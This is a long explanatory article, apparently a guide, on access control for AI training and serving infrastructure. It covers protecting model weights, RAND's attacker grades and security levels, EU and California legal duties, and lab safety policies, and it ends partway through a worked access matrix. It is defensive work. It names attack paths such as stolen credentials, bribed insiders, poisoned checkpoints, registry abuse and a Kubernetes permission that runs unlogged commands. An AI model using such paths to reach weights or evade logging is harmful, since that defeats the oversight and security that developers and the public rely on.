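# Access control for AI training and serving infrastructure, and how ISO 27001 and other security standards apply to it

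## What has to be protected and how access control works

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which identity may do what to which resource. AI developers apply it to their training infrastructure (the machines, storage and software used to train a model) and their serving infrastructure (where the trained model answers requests). They most want to protect the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weight files can run the model.

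Most of the techniques for controlling access to AI infrastructure come from ordinary corporate IT, as do the standards outsiders use to judge them. These are chiefly ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither was written for terabyte-sized model files, so much of the work is adapting their general rules to protect those files. The worked examples use an invented company with 200 staff, 10 of whom administer its computing cluster, and one model whose weights fill 1 terabyte.

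### From raw data to the servers that answer users

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the whole route at Poolside, which develops coding models. The route starts with a pool of about 27 trillion tokens (fragments of words) from web pages, code repositories, academic text and machine-written material. Automated pipelines parse, filter and de-duplicate this pool and store the result of each step. Data engineers write the pipelines, but programs do nearly all the reading and writing of data. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American policy research organization RAND, points out that developers often scrape such data from public sites or buy it from aggregators. They therefore never have the exclusive control over it that they have over the weights.

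The data then stream to the training cluster. Poolside used 6,144 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, for its larger model. A researcher starts a job by registering a configuration, and scheduling software places the job on machines. AI agents use the same entry point to design and run experiments and to monitor and debug training runs. Some of the people who work on a cluster may be employed by other companies. Five organizations jointly ran the 504-GPU cluster described in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026): SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the management software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage.

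Hardware fails often at this scale, so the training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights and whatever else the run needs to resume. Lablup counted 523 checkpoints in 55 days, about one every 2.2 hours in the main phase. Each took about 20 gigabytes per node (machine), or about 1.2 terabytes across the job's 60 nodes. Storage use grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes over the period, mostly because checkpoints accumulated. Checkpoints can also be stored in several places. Poolside keeps its own mainly in S3, Amazon's storage service. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding recent changes in the memory of the training machines and their neighbors, with full copies in remote storage. This speeds recovery but leaves model state in more places that need protection. A company may also need to keep older checkpoints after new ones arrive. Poolside,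 for example, made the final base version of its smaller model by averaging the last ten.

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. One group of GPUs updates the weights while another runs the model to produce new attempts, so the weights are copied from the first group to the second often. Poolside does this after every two training steps. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports taking 1.3 seconds to send a trillion-parameter model's weights from 256 training GPUs to 128 GPUs that run the model. At one byte per parameter, that is about a terabyte, the example company's entire asset. Because these transfers are legitimate, an alarm on large transfers inside such a cluster would go off constantly, so it has to sit at the cluster's edge.

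Evaluation means loading checkpoints onto additional machines to measure what the model can do. Versions that pass go into a model registry, a catalogue of versions that shows which one staff have approved for production. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes two ways a person with stolen credentials can abuse the registry. They can download the weights directly from it, bypassing the interface that customers use, or promote an unapproved version to production, perhaps one with a hidden flaw.

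Customers send prompts and get answers but never handle the weight files. The serving software reads them, and at Poolside it can start a new deployment in seconds, which would be impossible if a person had to approve every read. The people who run the machines also have privileged access, which NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists at the level of the host, the hypervisor (the program that divides one computer into several virtual ones), storage, network, data center and support. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that even a cloud provider whose operators cannot log in to a customer's virtual machine typically keeps an administration interface that can duplicate or reconfigure it.

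### Theft, tampering and blockage

Security specialists classify harms by the security property they violate. Confidentiality means that only authorized identities can read something, integrity means that nobody changes it without authorization, and availability means that authorized users can reach it when they need it.

The theft of model weights is an obvious failure of confidentiality. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief gets the trained model and pays only for the computing to run it. Many safeguards against misuse are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version. No one can recall a leaked copy, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most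 capable models of its time leaked.

Tampering with a checkpoint violates its integrity and can cause harm even if the checkpoint never leaves the company. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers attackers who replace legitimate weights with poisoned ones. It recommends that more than one person authorize each production deployment and that someone independently verify that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint. Engineers can compare the two using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Poolside hashes weights during training to catch faulty hardware. It compares the copies held by different groups of GPUs, and in this way traced corrupted arithmetic to a single machine. This check would miss an attacker who altered the checkpoint before every group loaded it, because all the copies would match. Models from outside the company carry the same risk. *An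 Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites a scan by Zhao and colleagues that found 91 malicious models on public sharing sites.

Access control also has to protect availability. Lablup's training job needed 60 of its cluster's 63 nodes at once, and the scheduler kept the job waiting unless it could grant all 60. Anyone with the right to reserve or switch off four nodes could therefore have stopped the run from starting. Lablup reports accidents and no attacks, but one accident gives an idea of the delay an attack could cause. When 60 nodes flooded the storage system with small read requests, startup took more than eight hours, compared with less than eight minutes after engineers fixed the problem.

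Most writing on AI companies concerns the first of these harms. RAND's study, the most detailed on the subject, deliberately covers only the theft and copying of weights, so a company that follows it closely still has to work out its own protection against tampering and blockage.

### How a system decides

Suppose a researcher at the example company wants to test last night's checkpoint. The system first authenticates the researcher, which means establishing who is making the request. A person might authenticate with a password and a hardware key, and a program might use a digital certificate. The system then checks authorization, which is whether this identity may perform this action on this file. A good system also logs the decision. An attacker with a researcher's login passes authentication as that researcher, and after that only authorization limits the damage.

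Companies write authorization rules in two main styles. Role-based access control attaches rights to a role, such as "evaluator", and then assigns people or programs to the role. Attribute-based access control decides each request using facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Such a rule might let members of the evaluation team read checkpoints labeled for internal testing, from a company laptop, while the project is open. Roles are easier to audit, because an auditor can list who holds each one, but they tend to give people more access than they need, because assigning an existing broad role is less work than defining a narrow one. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a countermeasure in which the company's internal access service used GPT-4 to suggest more specific roles to staff who asked for access, and people checked for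 bad suggestions.

Both styles aim for least privilege, which means giving each identity only the rights its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. If all 200 employees of the example company can read the checkpoint store, a thief can get in with any of their logins, but if only the 10 administrators can, the thief needs one of those 10. If administrators also have to request the right and lose it after an hour, a stolen login is of little use outside that hour unless the thief can also get a request approved. The protection depends heavily on how strictly a company applies the principle. At the lowest of RAND's five security levels, a few predefined roles such as engineering, human resources and IT are enough to satisfy it, which at an AI developer would put almost everyone with an interest in the weights into one role.

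Privileged access covers the rights to change a system, override its protections or reach its most sensitive contents. The 10 administrators have these rights. They can start a program on any machine and attach any storage to it. They can also rewrite the access rules, so they could remove a rule that bars them from reading the weights. Privileged access management (PAM) consists of the procedures and tools used to grant, limit, record and withdraw such rights. OpenAI's 2024 account describes two typical PAM measures. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from several parties, and grants of access to sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them.

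### The words the standards use

A control is a single technical or organizational safeguard listed in a standard. For example, a control could require that privileged rights expire after a set period or that new staff receive security training. An information security management system (ISMS) is a set of policies, risk assessments and reviews, not a software product. An organization uses it to choose its controls and keep them working.

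Certification is a formal statement by an outside auditor that an organization meets a standard within a stated scope. For ISO 27001, the auditor certifies the organization's information security management system (ISMS). The certificate is evidence that the company manages its risks systematically, but it does not establish that a capable intruder would fail to get the model weights. If the scope includes only the customer-facing product, the certificate does not cover the research cluster.

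An overlay adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how NIST writes overlays for AI. It selects controls from SP 800-53, modifies them for risks specific to the technology, adds guidance for implementers, and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. A mapping is a table that matches the requirements of one standard to those of another, or to the safeguards a company already has. NIST proposes one between SP 800-53 and its own guidance for developers of AI models. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* uses a similar table to match threats to controls, such as model theft to storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices.

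Tables like these save a company from answering the same question separately for every auditor and customer, but they cannot supply a control that is missing from every standard. In 2024, OpenAI was looking for a compliance scheme for its research environment. It called protecting model weights "a bespoke security problem" and expected to need its own controls in addition to existing standards.

### How this differs from ordinary IT

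A few files hold most of an AI developer's value. Someone who steals one directory of model weights may get nearly everything that the developer's data, algorithms and computing went into. The example company's terabyte of weights would fit on a portable drive, but its size still helps the defender a little. RAND considers weights easier to protect than a model's architecture (the design of its layers and connections), because an engineer can memorize an architecture, whereas terabytes have to cross a network or leave on a device, where someone might notice.

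The company cannot keep the weights offline either. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says that weights must be online in two places to be useful, on the servers that take requests from the internet and on the research machines where staff develop the next model, and that both are targets. Encryption protects the weights on disk and in transit, but the machine needs them decrypted during computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet mature enough for models of this size. So each serving machine the company adds must also hold the decrypted weights.

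Researchers at AI laboratories have routinely asked for copies of model weights, though in most firms it would be unusual for an employee to request a copy of the most valuable asset. Poolside treats self-service as a principle. Because the whole company shares the same tools and records, someone outside the core team could run the first post-training stages of its smaller model. Poolside credits this approach with helping it go from the start of training to release in five weeks. A company that narrows access gives up some of that speed, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorized to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

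RAND avoids the dispute by looking at what people do with the weights. It argues that most uses do not require free access to the files and could go through a restricted interface. This seems right, but RAND also concedes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) give full access, so someone has to rebuild those tools before the restriction is workable. Tighter controls can also seriously disrupt research. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI isolated its research workloads more strictly, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, the rights that accounts hold permanently. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", with a significant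 number of workloads still on hold at the time.

People are also a minority of the identities that need access rights. During reinforcement learning, Poolside runs several thousand containers at once, each a short-lived, isolated environment for running code. At that scale, the example company would have at least ten containers per employee. Most containers don't need access to the weights, but each runs code that a model wrote, so the company has to control what that code can reach. Agents that help with research pose a harder problem, because Poolside's can consult the full history of experiments and the files those experiments produced. A manager can review the rights of 200 employees every few months, but a container may be gone within the hour, so software has to grant and revoke its rights. Anyone who can edit that software's rules can decide what thousands of programs may read.

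## Choosing which attackers to defend against and which requirements apply

How strict access rules need to be depends on who will try to get around them. Rules that stop a hobbyist may not slow an intelligence service at all, but the measures that might stop an intelligence service would prevent most research teams from working. So a company has to decide which attackers to defend against before it writes the rules. It also has to check whether the law or its own public commitments limit that choice.

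### Five grades of attacker

The usual scale for grading attackers comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights, for which RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The scale has five levels, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), based on the resources behind a single operation. RAND's second study in this area, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same definitions.

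| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for an easy target | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or company insider | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
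| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

OC5 is what people usually mean by a determined state. Its 1,000 experts have skills years ahead of public knowledge and use infrastructure the state has built over decades. The state can also intercept communications for them and give them legal cover.

The figures for OC3 describe outside groups. RAND puts employees in the same category, although they have far less money and skill, because they start with access that an outside group would have to gain. RAND judges that defending against either takes about the same investment.

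How often attackers operate matters as well as how strong they are. The top states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most, so a mid-sized AI company is much more likely to face an OC4 attacker than an OC5 one.

RAND also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Three concern access control directly: attackers can steal or guess credentials, break the access control system itself, or go around it, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. The other six are running unauthorized code, attacks specific to AI (such as a prompt that makes a system execute code), eavesdropping and other unusual routes into data or networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate.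 Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with flawless login procedures can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals can leave those eight aside. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed much more about criminals than about states. RAND suspects its scores understate the threat from states, because many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the judgments behind the scores for states.

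### How the access rules tighten

RAND matches each grade of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 relies heavily on trust. The company gives the relevant groups of employees access to the weights and logs which account opened them and when. The second factor at login can be a text message.

At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops. Anyone who accesses them, or code that can read them, must use a hardware security key, and must use it again for every action or after a short interval such as 60 seconds. The system logs these actions in records that nobody can edit. The whole relevant development team may still have access, and RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model even though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At the example company, SL2 would stop a thief who had tricked a researcher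 into revealing a password, but would do little to stop a researcher who wanted to take the weights.

SL3 makes restricted interfaces compulsory, so that even authorized users can no longer read the weights directly. RAND puts numbers on this:

- at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, behind a limit on how much data comes out;
- at most 50 may work with the weights freely on an isolated network;
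- at most 20 may make copies, and each copying operation needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND recommends that nobody keep permanent access, that two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that no outside service be allowed to reach the weights. It also recommends two independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

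At SL4 the company stops trusting software at the critical points. It keeps the weights in a physically separate setup, and hardware limits the data that can leave that setup each year to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size, or 50 gigabytes for the example company's 1 terabyte. At least 24 hours must pass between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles the weights. Without the delay, an intruder who controlled several employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. Guards and electronic systems together prevent any one or two people from physically reaching the machines without further approval. The number of independent layers rises to four.

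SL5 requires either a network with no outside connection or purpose-built devices that can run and fine-tune the model but cannot release its weights. It also requires eight independent security layers and supervision of everyone who enters the site. Even the company cannot recover a lost key. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving this level was "currently not possible".

These lists are expert judgments about what each attacker would find difficult. RAND did not test them by having attackers of known ability attack systems at known levels, and it describes the levels as a means of calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Meeting every item on the SL3 list gives a company good reason to think a syndicate would struggle, but does not prove it.

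### Know-how is harder to fence in than weights

A thief can also steal the methods that produced the weights instead of the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method doesn't give the thief a working model immediately, but it can improve every model they build afterwards if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it.

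The study draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of these involve watching or talking to people, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or getting an employee to explain a technique. The experts thought even OC1 attackers could use several of the vectors, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

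Weights can stay on a few servers, but the people who apply an insight, such as a model's architecture, need to know it and have it in their documents and on their laptops. An insight may also be small enough to memorize, and the most valuable ones are not always the longest to describe. For example, the attention mechanism used in today's language models could leak through an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a terabyte for years would not prevent such a leak.

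The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, add compartmentalization measures to the ones that protect model weights. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company creates formal compartments and uses its identity system to enforce lists of authorized people. At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption, and staff face restrictions on travel and remote work. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and some staff might live on site.

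Such rules hinder research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. An AI coding assistant that can search the entire codebase may show one team's secrets to another, so a company that limits what each team can see has to limit its assistants in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose different levels for the two kinds of asset, for example SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

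### Where the laboratories stand

Companies say little about which attackers they could stop, so most published assessments are informed guesses. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May talk on data centers and model weights, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few might have begun parts of SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, and based the estimate on contact with the companies.

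Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, assessed the companies individually later that year in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's statement that it had reached SL2 credible. xAI had said that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical model information, a claim Stein-Perlman called very implausible. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

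These estimates may show progress from SL2 to SL3 in about a year, but different people made them, with different access and no common test, so some of the rise may only reflect those differences. An incident in April 2026 is another reason for caution. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that the company had given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but RAND's SL3 requires any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the company itself, and this contractor's access evidently was not.

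### What the law requires

Developers of large models face binding security duties in the European Union's AI Act and in California's SB 53. Neither law mentions RAND's levels.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also withstand outsiders who try to alter their behavior, for instance by poisoning the training data or the model. The article is mostly about tampering, although it also mentions attacks on confidentiality. The Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to supply the technical detail.

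Article 55 is more important for model developers. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but its preamble lists dangers such as model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests measures including digital and physical access controls.

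This duty has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives providers one way to show that they comply. Each signatory must state which attackers its security should withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing. The code's security measures resemble those on RAND's lists and include a register of every device that holds the weights, multifactor authentication for people with access to them, a review of that access at least every six months, and background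 checks. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. The security commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

The attackers named in the code roughly match RAND's OC3. The Act sets no security level, but a signatory that aimed only for SL2, which doesn't cover insiders, would struggle to explain how it met its commitment.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main security duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by insiders and outsiders. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer can comply by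 following a modest plan. Falling short of an ambitious plan is a violation, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of the weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might never have to report a theft under that heading.

### What companies have promised

Most leading AI developers have published their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds commitments to securing model weights in 11 of these policies. The commitments differ greatly in how specific they are and how easily the company can change them.

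Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Only the industry recommendations call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", both for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For the weapons case, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

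Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) were stricter on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that paused alone would fall behind careless ones. The promise that matters most against state attackers therefore depends on what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and addresses SB 53 in separate documents.

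The name ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with SL3. Some of the access rules that Anthropic planned for ASL-3 in October 2024 resemble RAND's. Under these rules, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and then receives temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. But in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

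Google DeepMind ties its framework more closely to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The SL2 recommendation is in tension with the code of practice that Google has signed, which requires protection against insiders.

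The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two tiers of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires stronger security at each without specifying what level of attacker it must withstand. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* criticizes OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Flexible wording lets a security team adapt quickly, but it gives outsiders no standard to check the company's security against.

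### Can anyone keep out a determined state?

Nevo, lead author on RAND's first study, makes the fullest case for pursuing SL5. AI is becoming part of defense and critical infrastructure, but its developers bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw for use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Companies that spend heavily on security also lose ground to rivals that don't. Nevo therefore wants the US government to help develop the necessary tools now, so that SL5 is available if needed, without requiring every developer to adopt it. The program would start with small pilot facilities that run finished models and could lead to government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars.

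Thiergart also warns of sabotage. Once AI systems do much of AI research, an attack that delayed one country's effort by weeks might decide who leads, even if both sides already had equally good models. Thiergart doubts that companies can simply copy government practice, because security clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and the strict compartments of secret programs would slow research too much. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a model could still answer customers' requests at SL5.

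Skeptics object that the goal is out of reach. They argue that a useful model has to run on many machines, and that an attacker with 1,000 experts and years to work will break into one of them or recruit someone who has access. Some of RAND's interviewees thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Skeptics also doubt that companies would accept the isolation that SL5 requires, and expect them to adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. They think the money would do more good if spent on preparing for the consequences of theft.

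The objection is hard to dispute for a private company acting alone, and the advocates of SL5 mostly accept it. RAND expects that SL5 will need help from the national security community, Thiergart says that it requires government and industry to work together, and Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a leading model and defend it against such an attacker. The disagreement is over whether a company with a government's support could succeed. Published evidence cannot settle this, because states keep their best attacks and defenses secret. RAND's interviewees ranged from those who thought nothing would work to those who thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements but does not show that a system meeting them would withstand such an attacker.

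RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. This definition allows for some to succeed, so it is a weaker standard than SL5's critics sometimes assume. Partial progress is also useful because a state will attempt fewer thefts if each one costs $500 million rather than $5 million. That is a good argument for governments to fund the research, but not for a company of 200 people to make SL5 its target.

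### A target for the example company

The example company should aim for SL3 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

Suppose the company sells in Europe and trained its model with 2 × 10^25 operations. Article 55 then applies, but SB 53's framework duty does not, because the training run was below California's threshold. Suppose also that the company has signed the code of practice and that nobody can download a better model for free, since otherwise there would be little reason to steal this one. The company must then plan for insiders, so SL2 is not enough. Its structure is another reason to plan for them, because an outsider who takes over one of the ten administrators' accounts has the same access as a dishonest administrator. Measures that restrain the administrators therefore work against both.

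SL4 would cost too much. RAND expects a security team of about 100 people at that level, which is half of the company's 200 staff. For SL3 it suggests two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. Five percent would be only 10 people, so the suggested team is 24, or 12 percent of the staff. That is still a heavy burden, and if the company chooses a smaller team, it should record the shortfall and the reasons for it.

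RAND's limits on the number of people with access suit laboratories much larger than this one. A cap of 100 people would let half the company run code on the weights, so the company should set far lower caps.

ISL2 is the sensible compromise for know-how. A company this small depends on researchers talking to one another, so formal compartments would hurt it more than they would hurt a large laboratory. The company can still restrict knowledge of its few most valuable training methods to the people who use them.

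This choice leaves the company exposed to OC4 attackers, and its management should accept that risk explicitly. The company should reconsider the choice if its next model could give serious help with weapons development, or if a defense ministry starts to rely on it. Some preparations for SL4 take so long that they should begin before either happens. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the company's hardware. The company should therefore ask for an option on such a room when it next negotiates a data center contract.

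## Listing the assets, the access paths and the rights each role needs

The example company has chosen SL3 for its weights. At that level, RAND allows weights in only a small number of centrally managed places, a condition the company does not yet meet. It keeps its model files, data and logs in one shared bucket (a named storage area in a cloud service). All 180 technical staff can read the bucket, as can 30 service accounts (the identities that programs use). The other 20 staff, who work in finance, sales and similar jobs, cannot read it.

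The company lists what it has to protect and every path someone could use to reach it. It then draws up an access matrix (a table of who may do what to each asset) and removes the rights that nobody needs.

### The asset inventory

| Asset | What a thief or saboteur gains | Where the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | A working model | Bucket, serving machines, backups |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A model nearly as good, if saved late in training | Bucket, training machines |
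| Optimizer state | The means to resume the training run | Inside the checkpoints |
| Fine-tuned variants | A model adapted to a task, perhaps with fewer safeguards | Bucket, evaluation machines |
| Training and evaluation data | Private text, test answers, a place to plant flaws | Bucket |
| Training code | The company's methods, and a way to alter its next model | Code repository, laptops |
| Keys | Whatever the keys unlock | Key service, configuration files |
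| Logs that contain prompts | Customers' confidential text | Bucket, monitoring tools |

Optimizer state consists of running statistics that the training software keeps for each weight. It can make a checkpoint several times as large as the weights alone, so suppose each of the company's full checkpoints takes 5 terabytes.

RAND names five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on large models, internal use, the public service, and installations run by another organization. Checking all five helps the company find copies that a search of the main storage bucket would miss. RAND also treats as sensitive any code that can access the weights and any configuration file that affects their security, so the company should list its deployment scripts too. Every entry needs a named owner who decides on access requests, and every checkpoint needs a deletion date.

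### Every path to each asset

A storage permission covers only direct access. If the company cut the list of people who can read the bucket from 180 to its 10 administrators and changed nothing else, its 108 researchers, evaluators and data engineers could still read the bucket by running jobs on the cluster, so 118 people would have access.

Many clusters run on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts and manages containers. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who may start a workload in a namespace (a named subdivision of a cluster) can also attach that namespace's storage and secrets, and run the workload as any of its service accounts. Boundaries inside a namespace are weak, so the company needs separate namespaces for jobs that may read weights and jobs that may not.

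Debug shells let an engineer type commands on a running machine, including a serving machine with decrypted weights in memory. Some rights that look harmless also allow this. In Kubernetes, a "get" permission on the nodes/proxy resource sounds read-only, but its holder can run commands in every container on the machines it covers, and the normal audit log does not record those commands.

Notebooks, the web pages in which researchers write and run code, run with the rights of the account they run under. A shared notebook can give a whole team one person's access. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that holds the weights and the few systems that must read them. Code must be tested and signed before it enters. An SL3 company can be less strict, but it should at least keep everyday notebooks away from the full model.

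Backups are often less well protected than the original data. RAND cites Uber, where attackers reached user data through database backups in a less secure environment, and Microsoft, which exposed 38 terabytes of data in 2023 through an access token that gave access to more than intended. That data included backups of employees' workstations, which contained passwords and keys.

A build pipeline turns source code into the programs that run on the servers. Anyone who can change the model server's code without review can make it send the weights elsewhere, even without permission to open the weight files. Google Cloud (2025) says its cluster software verifies that someone has reviewed and approved code before it runs, particularly code that can access sensitive data.

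Emergency accounts also belong on the list. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people in operations or legal departments may hold "break glass" access to all the encryption keys. Staff in some of these departments know little about technology, which makes them easier targets than the engineers.

### What the cloud provider is responsible for

On rented machines, some of the paths belong to another company. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, publishes a division of responsibility by layer:

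| Layer | Responsible party |
|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware, network | Provider |
| Kubernetes control plane, including the scheduler | Provider |
| Operating system image and drivers | Provider supplies them; customer chooses when to update |
| Namespaces and access rules | Shared; customer sets them within the provider's limits |
| Jobs, container images and software the customer installs | Customer |
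| Storage volumes | Provider runs them; customer requests and sizes them |
| Data inside the volumes | Customer |

The last row matters most for weights. CoreWeave does not organize, protect or clean up the data in a customer's storage, so an over-shared bucket or a forgotten checkpoint is the customer's responsibility. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for cloud companies that use NVIDIA's designs, adds the end user as a third party, responsible for user authentication and for the data that the application uses or generates.

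The cloud provider's staff are another access path, and providers limit it in different ways. AWS says its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data in several core services, including its virtual machines. Technicians who want to enter an AWS data center must specify which layer of the building they need, and their access expires. Google Cloud normally requires a second Google employee to approve access to customer data, and customers can sign up for a service through which Google asks for their approval as well. During an outage, Google's engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval, but the system logs what they do.

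These are the providers' accounts of their own rules, and a customer can verify little of them alone. But the example company can hold its encryption keys outside the provider's systems, as Google Cloud allows, so that the provider's staff cannot decrypt stored files without the company's consent. This doesn't protect weights already decrypted in a machine's memory, which need hardware safeguards. The company should record that remaining risk next to its matrix, because it cannot set the rights of the provider's staff.

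### The access matrix before and after

In both tables, R means read and W means write. "Final weights" includes released variants, and "checkpoints" includes optimizer state and unreleased variants.

**Before**

| Identity | Final weights | Checkpoints | Training data | Test data | Code | Keys | Prompt logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers (76) | RW | RW | RW | RW | RW | – | RW |
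| Evaluators (12) | RW | RW | RW | RW | R | – | RW |
| Data engineers (20) | RW | RW | RW | RW | RW | – | RW |
| Product engineers (38) | R | R | R | R | RW | – | R |
| Security staff (24) | R | R | R | R | R | – | R |
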